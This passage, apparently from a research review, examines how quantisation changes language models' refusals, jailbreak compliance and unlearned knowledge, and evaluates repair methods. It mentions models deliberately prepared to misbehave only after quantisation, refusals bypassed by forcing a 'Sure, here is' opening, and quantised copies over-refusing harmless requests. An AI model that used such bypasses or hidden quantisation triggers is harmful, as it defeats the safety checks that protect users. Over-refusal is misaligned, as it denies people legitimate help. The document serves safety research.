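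The experiment supports the claim that one cannot predict the direction of a shift from the size of the error. It does not show that rounding does more damage than a typical random error, because the effects of the random errors varied widely. For Llama, the three shuffled versions changed compliance by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, and the three with bell-shaped noise changed it by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. These six values have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The real copy's change of −10.3 points is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average, and six values are too few to make that difference convincing. The reversal doesn't settle the question either, because reversing a random error would probably reverse its effect too.

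Kaya's results also add to the evidence that quality checks do not reliably detect changes in safety. One common check measures how much probability the quantised model assigns to the original's harmless replies. MXFP4 scored worst on this check in every model, yet it did not shift Qwen2.5-3B's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts. With half the rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B's score was almost unchanged, but its compliance rate had already fallen by 5.8 points.

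Studies of simpler decisions also disagree about whether rounding acts like noise. Shewale and colleagues, whose flip formula appears in the first section, model it as random noise on the margin. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu and colleagues propose instead that rounding shrinks margins by a roughly constant factor and adds an offset:

new margin ≈ c·(old margin) + b

where c is usually below 1. With b = 0, shrinking alone never changes a decision, because the margin keeps its sign. An offset favours one answer, so it could produce a one-sided shift in refusals, which noise centred on zero would not explain as easily. When *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the formula to a small decision model, c was 1.00, 0.99 and 1.01 at 8, 6 and 5 bits, so there was no shrinking to speak of. The scatter around the line grew from 0.14 to 0.74, as the noise account predicts. These results leave open what happens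 to refusals in chat models at 4 bits.

### Refusing harmless requests

The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, which might make it seem safer. Kaya therefore also tried 250 plainly safe requests and 210 harmless requests written like jailbreaks. The table gives the share of these requests that each original model refused, with the change after 4-bit rounding in brackets.

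| Model | Plainly safe requests | Harmless requests in jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% (−6.4) | 8.6% (−1.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2% (−0.4) | 9.5% (+5.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% (+1.2) | 21.0% (−8.6) |

The Llama copy refused more of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It seems to have become more sensitive to their style, and it had not become better at recognising harm. A test with only harmful prompts would count this change as an improvement, but users with legitimate requests would find the model less useful. The result for jailbreak-style requests is exploratory and would be weaker after correction for multiple comparisons.

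### Why the studies disagree

Bit width explains some of the disagreement. At 8 bits, most results are reassuring. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and Q8_0 changed refusals by at most 2.6 points in Kadadekar's tests. Al Hakim and colleagues found that models quantised with FP8 or LLM.int8(), another 8-bit method, stayed closer to the original than those quantised with GPTQ or AWQ. They credit dynamic quantisation, which sets some of the scale factors while the model runs. But GPTQ and AWQ used only 4 bits, and SmoothQuant, a static 8-bit method, was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on two of the three models, so bit width is the more likely explanation.

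At 4 bits and below, the quantisation method can matter more than the number of bits. Using the judge's labels, Kadadekar found that refusals changed by up to 16 points for the 2-bit Q2_K and up to 57 points for the 4-bit AWQ. Studies that compare "moderate" with "extreme" compression can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they use different methods.

Even tests of the same model and method can give conflicting results. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 23 points and GPTQ lowered it by 21. In Kaya's, AWQ had no clear effect and GPTQ made the model less compliant. The two studies used different prompts and different conversions of the model, so the rounding errors may also have differed. Kadadekar also added the AWQ and GPTQ tests to an earlier set of GGUF results, so differences in software might account for part of the drop in refusals. The two studies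 had similar results for Q4_K_M, which changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models and caused no significant shift in either model Kaya tested it on.

The choice of prompts matters because quantisation mostly changes decisions with small margins. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, the original model's top answer had a probability below 70% on 16% of questions, and these questions accounted for 86% of the answers that NVFP4 changed in one model. *Sirius-Tiamat* reports that 4% of the items in one set had a margin below 1, compared with 59% in public test sets. This difference largely explains why the same rounding changed more decisions in the public sets. Blatantly harmful requests that a model refuses with confidence should therefore reveal less about the effects of quantisation than borderline ones.

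The effect of quantisation on safety also depends on language, so testing only in English can miss the largest losses. Al Hakim and colleagues graded replies to harmful requests in three languages. GPTQ reduced Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies from 83.3% to 78.7% in English, from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean and from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic.

Graders can differ by more than the effect under study. For one of Kadadekar's models, a keyword search and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. In Kaya's test with replies already begun for the model, the judge labelled 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38% harmful without knowing which version had produced them. Much of this gap came from replies that reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Kaya's labels give a larger shift for the 4-bit copy, 19.4 points compared with 6.2 from the judge's, but the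 confidence interval runs from 6 to 33 points.

Some graders also classify unusable output as harmful. SmoothQuant made Gemma-7B produce invalid or irrelevant text, and two automatic graders used by Al Hakim and colleagues labelled every reply a successful attack. The linguists in the 2025 study would have counted such replies as errors.

The judge may also be quantised, as Kaya's was. Shewale and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of the verdicts of a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B. The judge's accuracy hardly changed, because 94 verdicts moved in one direction and 96 in the other. If such changes are equally common in both directions, they add noise to a safety comparison without biasing it.

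Most of these tests also fix the method for choosing each token. Kaya used the most likely token at each step, except in one side experiment. Deployed models often choose at random among likely tokens, so *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) varied precision and randomness together. Kaya cites it as a study that found little change at 4 bits, or more refusals.

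Quantisation-aware training, which retrains the model, seems to damage safety more than post-training quantisation does. Al Hakim and colleagues report that Kharinaev's team and *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* both found this. But Al Hakim and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals without any quantisation. Comparing the quantised model with a full-precision one fine-tuned on the same data would show how much of the damage comes from rounding.

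There is less evidence on model size. AWQ and GPTQ reduced refusals about three times as much in Llama-3.2-1B as in Llama-3.2-3B, and Al Hakim and colleagues report that Kharinaev's team found larger models more consistent across methods. This fits the earlier finding that smaller Qwen3 models amplify rounding errors more. But model families differ in training as well as size, and most of the detailed safety tests cover only models with up to about 8 billion weights. The exception is Xu and colleagues, who tested larger models but quantised the cache, not the weights.

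### Unlearning undone by rounding

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private data or the text of a copyrighted book. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues found that quantisation can restore much of this knowledge. When they tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

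Such methods change the weights only slightly, so the original and the unlearned weights often round to the same value. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.45 to 0.48. With the 3-bit step of 0.2 from the first section, these are 2.25 and 2.4 steps. Both round to 2, so the quantised weight is the same as it would be without unlearning. With 8 bits the step is about 0.0047, and the two weights round to 95 and 102 steps, so the change survives. With 3 bits, quantisation therefore brings the model closer to its state before unlearning, and a test of the full-precision model would not show that the knowledge is still there.

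The failures described so far are accidental, but someone can also deliberately prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation. A safety test of the original is therefore not enough to show that a quantised copy is safe, particularly if the model comes from an untrusted source. The test has to use the exact version that people will run, including its cache settings. A different conversion with the same number of bits has different rounding errors and needs its own test.

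## From 2024: why refusals change, and attempts to preserve them

Kaya's altered copies linked changes in refusals to specific rounding errors, but did not show what those errors change inside the model. Several explanations of how refusal works at full precision are well supported, but the evidence that quantisation affects refusals through the same mechanisms is weaker.

### One direction in the activations

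A model's activations at one point in a text are a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in that space. Editing the model's weights can remove this direction. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested an edited copy of Qwen3-4B on 313 forbidden requests. It gave harmful replies to 90.4% of them, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary model. Because this is an intervention, it is strong evidence that the direction matters for refusal.

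Chhabra and Khalili, whom Kaya cites, found that 8-bit and AWQ quantisation barely turned the direction. But rounding could still move a model's activations along it. Kaya measured their position along the direction just before each reply. In the test where 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B complied more often, its activations had moved 0.80 units towards compliance. Halving the rounding error reduced the movement to 0.36, doubling the error increased it to 2.16, and reversing the error moved the activations slightly the other way.

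That fits the explanation well, but the results from other copies do not. MXFP4 moved the activations by 0.61 and one random error moved them by 0.66, but neither made the model more compliant. In the main 4-bit copy, the activations on jailbreak prompts moved by 1.42 with no increase in compliance. Across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between movement and compliance was weak enough to be due to chance. For Llama-3.2-3B the correlation was barely significant, and the version whose behaviour changed most had moved in the wrong direction.

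The link between quantisation and this direction is therefore only a correlation so far. A direct test would be to return the quantised model's activations to their original position and check whether the original refusals come back. Prosvirnin and colleagues mention a related experiment, which restores the original weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model, but they give no figures and don't make clear whether they ran it.

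### A small share of the weights

If refusal depends on relatively few weights, rounding those few badly could be enough to damage it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, scored each weight in a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by

|weight × gradient of the loss|

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They then retrained only the highest-scoring weights to restore refusals.

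| Share of weights retrained | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| none | 42.2% |
| 20% | 13.9% |
| 40% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 1.6% |

Retraining a fifth of the weights achieved about 70% of the possible improvement, but achieving nearly all of it required retraining 60%. Changing the selected weights was enough to restore most refusals, but the experiment did not include a comparison with randomly chosen weights, so a random fifth might have worked too.

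Al Hakim and colleagues compared this score with their own. For each score, they kept the top 20% of weights in Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. Chen and colleagues' score led to fewer harmful replies on one set of harmful requests (3.4% against 4.8%) but more on another (9.3% against 6.7%), so it isn't clear that either score identifies the weights that matter.

### A thin margin at the start of the reply

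Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has already begun "Sure, here is" tends to go on to comply. If that opening and a refusal are almost equally likely, a small rounding error can change which one the model produces, just as it can change a classifier's decision on an input near the decision boundary.

Kaya tested this by controlling how replies began. With no forced opening, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. When every reply was forced to begin "Sure, here is", the difference shrank to 1.3 points, which is within the range of chance. The rounding error therefore seems to affect how this model opens its reply, but the comparison is not exact because the forced opening also made the original more compliant. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, by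 contrast, was more compliant than its original mainly when the reply already had a strongly compliant opening, even one of only two tokens.

Refusals seem to be more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added random noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The smallest amount they report raised perplexity from 8.3 to 10.4 and harmful replies from 10.7% to 14.7%. Rounding the weights to 4 bits did less damage to the model's predictions, raising perplexity only to 9.0, but more damage to its refusals, raising harmful replies to 21.0%. This result comes from a single model, but it agrees with Kaya's finding that the pattern of the error matters as well as its size.

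### The chat format

Chat models learn to refuse within a fixed format that uses special markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026), by Park, Kim and Lee, argues that compression undermines the safety that depends on this format. According to Kaya, they started the model's replies with compliant text in GGUF copies and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

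That result alone does not show that the format is the cause. Rounding to 2 bits damages small models in many ways, and a compliant opening also gets past refusals in full-precision models. Sending the same requests with and without the markers, at each precision, would help separate these explanations.

### Recognising danger without refusing

A model might also stop recognising that a request is dangerous. Prosvirnin and colleagues looked for this in the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They used a "Jacobian lens", which turns each layer's activations into a ranked list of tokens the model is ready to use. They then counted how many of the top 100 tokens were on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality.

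Their recognition score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt produces a higher count than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means no recognition and 1 means perfect separation. The harmless prompts contained alarming words, so vocabulary alone could not distinguish them from the dangerous ones. They calculated a second score the same way from words that signal willingness to help.

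| Model | Recognition, 16-bit → 4-bit | Willingness, 16-bit → 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% |

Recognition hardly changed in any model at 8 bits, and at 4 bits it fell noticeably only in the smallest. Willingness rose more, and Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that greater compliance with dangerous prompts is the main vulnerability of quantised models. Their own behavioural tests do not support this, because harmful replies did not increase in any of the four models.

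The willingness score is also hard to interpret. Gemma refused 96% of the dangerous prompts yet scored well above 0.5, probably because polite refusals contain helpful-sounding words. A change in the score after quantisation could therefore reflect the wording of refusals. The researchers acknowledge that these scores are correlational and cannot show what causes a refusal.

### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

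The simplest remedy is not to round the weights that seem to matter most. Al Hakim and colleagues give each weight the score

(sensitivity of the safety loss) − β·(sensitivity of the general loss)

where sensitivity is the average squared gradient and β is usually 1. Subtracting the second term avoids selecting weights that matter for everything. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. This requires 128 examples from each of four datasets and no retraining.

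| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, Do-Not-Answer | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Harmful replies, HEx-PHI | 9.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Safe replies, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Safe replies, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Safe replies, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

The protected copy showed no loss of ordinary ability. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, its win rate against a reference model was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for plain AWQ and 66.8% for the original.

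The gains in Korean and Arabic are too large for the explanation offered. Keeping weights unchanged should bring the copy closer to the original, but here the copy became far safer than the original. The remaining rounding errors may happen to favour refusal, as they did in Kaya's 4-bit Llama. That copy also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, and Al Hakim and colleagues did not test whether theirs did too. The other two models improved much less.

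Protection also uses up most of the memory that quantisation saves. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is

0.6·16 + 0.4·4 = 11.2 bits per weight

before counting the record of which weights are protected. An 8-bit copy is smaller, and most tests find that 8-bit copies refuse almost as the original does. Protecting only 20% brings the average down to 6.4 bits. On Llama, that version still gave fewer harmful replies than plain AWQ on both tests, at 4.8% and 6.7%, although its score on a multiple-choice safety test fell by about 2 points.

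### Q-resafe: learning from the original's replies

Chen and colleagues patch a model after quantisation. They send each prompt in a calibration set to both the original and the quantised copy, and label the original's reply as preferred and the copy's as rejected. They then train the copy with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β·(gain for the preferred reply − gain for the rejected reply))

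Here σ is the sigmoid function, and each gain is the rise in the reply's log-probability since the patching began. The loss falls as the copy becomes more likely to answer as the original did. Only the highest-scoring 60% of the weights can change, and the method rounds the changes to the same low-bit format.

The main example is a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat made with QLoRA, which trains small additional matrices on top of quantised weights. The original model gave harmful replies to 0.3% of requests, the 4-bit copy to 42.2% and the patched copy to 1.8%. The copy's score on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, rose from 6.4 to 7.1 after patching. Patching took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. It is unclear how much data the patching used, because the setup describes ten harmless conversations, but the dataset listed for this experiment is Ultrachat_200k, which contains about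 200,000.

Most of the damage that the patch repaired probably did not come from rounding. With harmless training data, 42.3% of replies were harmful after QLoRA at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. For LLM-QAT, another method, the figures were 16.9% and 15.1%. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit figures should be much lower. This suggests that fine-tuning explains much of the loss of safety attributed to quantisation-aware training.

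Choosing which weights to update mainly saved time. In a separate comparison, Q-resafe and ordinary preference training on the same kind of copy both reached 2.4% harmful replies, but Q-resafe took 1.2 hours and ordinary training took 3.8. The patch worked less well at lower precision, leaving 5.9% harmful replies at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits.

### Q-realign: tuning the quantiser for safety

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantisation to undo damage from fine-tuning. They first train a simple linear classifier on each layer of the original chat model to separate activations from harmful and harmless prompts. They then quantise the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, adjusting the scale factors and clipping limits to minimise a different loss for each kind of prompt:

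harmless: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

harmful: λ·log(1 + exp(−(a·ĥ + c)))

In the first term, Wh is the layer's output before quantisation and Ŵĥ is its output afterwards, so minimising the difference helps preserve ordinary behaviour. In the second term, a·ĥ + c is the classifier's score, and minimising the loss pushes harmful prompts further onto the harmful side. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

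The baseline was Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with 10% malicious examples. Its rate of harmful replies fell from 44.2% to 8.7% with 8-bit weights and activations, while its accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. Gemma2-9B's rate of harmful replies fell more, from 67.1% to 4.0%, but it lost 2.3 points of accuracy. Tuning used 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and needed no examples of good refusals. The classifiers required another 1,000 prompts.

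*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* proposes projecting quantised parameters back into "safety-aligned subspaces". A related method for full-precision models, SafeLoRA, reduced harmful replies only to 34.0% in Tan and colleagues' tests.

Q-realign's success is evidence that separating harmful from harmless prompts helps a model to refuse. This evidence is better than a correlation because Q-realign moves the activations. But the tuning can also change other things, and the experiments do not show that ordinary quantisation reduces this separation.

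The method also shows how a safety score can mislead. With 4-bit weights and activations, harmful replies fell to 2.9%, the lowest figure of all. The researchers rightly call that score meaningless, because accuracy also fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the text became less coherent.

### Training a model to withstand rounding

Liu and colleagues work on the model before quantisation. Their method tries to find weights whose neighbours are also safe, so that rounding has less chance of undoing the safety training. It uses zeroth-order optimisation, which needs only values of the loss at nearby points. For weights θ, a random direction v and a small distance β, it estimates the gradient as

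(f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)) / (2β) · v

Suppose a model refuses correctly as long as one weight lies between 0.42 and 0.90, and training leaves that weight at 0.45. The loss is flat there, so ordinary training does not move it. Rounding to steps of 0.2 gives 0.40, and the refusals fail. A zeroth-order step with βv = 0.05 tests the weight at 0.50, where the refusals work, and at 0.40, where they fail, so it moves the weight upwards. At 0.55, the weight would round to 0.60 and the model would still refuse correctly.

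The full procedure starts with 100 steps of ordinary safety training on the CB-Safety dataset. It then adds noise to each layer in turn, and separately quantises each layer, to find the layers where the safety loss rises most. The zeroth-order steps change only these layers. The table gives the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies that the HarmBench classifier labelled harmful.

| Stage | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
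|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| After zeroth-order steps | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. With only the weights at 4 bits, the zeroth-order steps added nothing on this measure, though two other graders found small gains. Applying the steps to all layers worked better, reducing harmful replies to 6.7%, so limiting them to selected layers did not always help. The benefit of the steps was clearer when activations were also at 4 bits, with another grader's figure falling from 25.0% to 17.7%.

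The zeroth-order steps took two and a half minutes, and the ordinary training took 19 minutes. With 4-bit weights, average accuracy on 11 standard tasks fell from 65.3% to 62.2% over the whole procedure, and most of the drop again came from the ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one zeroth-order step reduces the average rise in loss under random noise. This result does not bound the effect of a particular rounding error, so a model can be safe on average under such noise and still be unsafe after quantisation.

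### Compared with a counterexample loop

A successful run of counterexample-guided quantisation ends with a proof. Each of the four remedies improves an average over prompts, but none proves that every prompt passes. After Q-resafe, for example, roughly one harmful request in 55 still succeeded.

Q-resafe comes closest to using failures, because it trains on the quantised copy's own replies. But it marks all of these replies as worse than the original model's, even any that are equally good, and collects them only once. Like QNNRepair for image classifiers, it uses the original's behaviour to correct the copy and stops without a proof. The zeroth-order method uses measured damage to choose layers, but does not search for prompts that still fail after quantisation. Critical-weight protection and Q-realign use fixed sets of prompts.

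A developer could turn Q-resafe into a loop by running an automated search for jailbreaks on the patched copy, adding the successful prompts to the training data and patching again. Every patch changes the weights, so the developer would have to retest the prompts that had already passed. The loop could end only when the search found no more jailbreaks, and an untried prompt could still produce a harmful reply.
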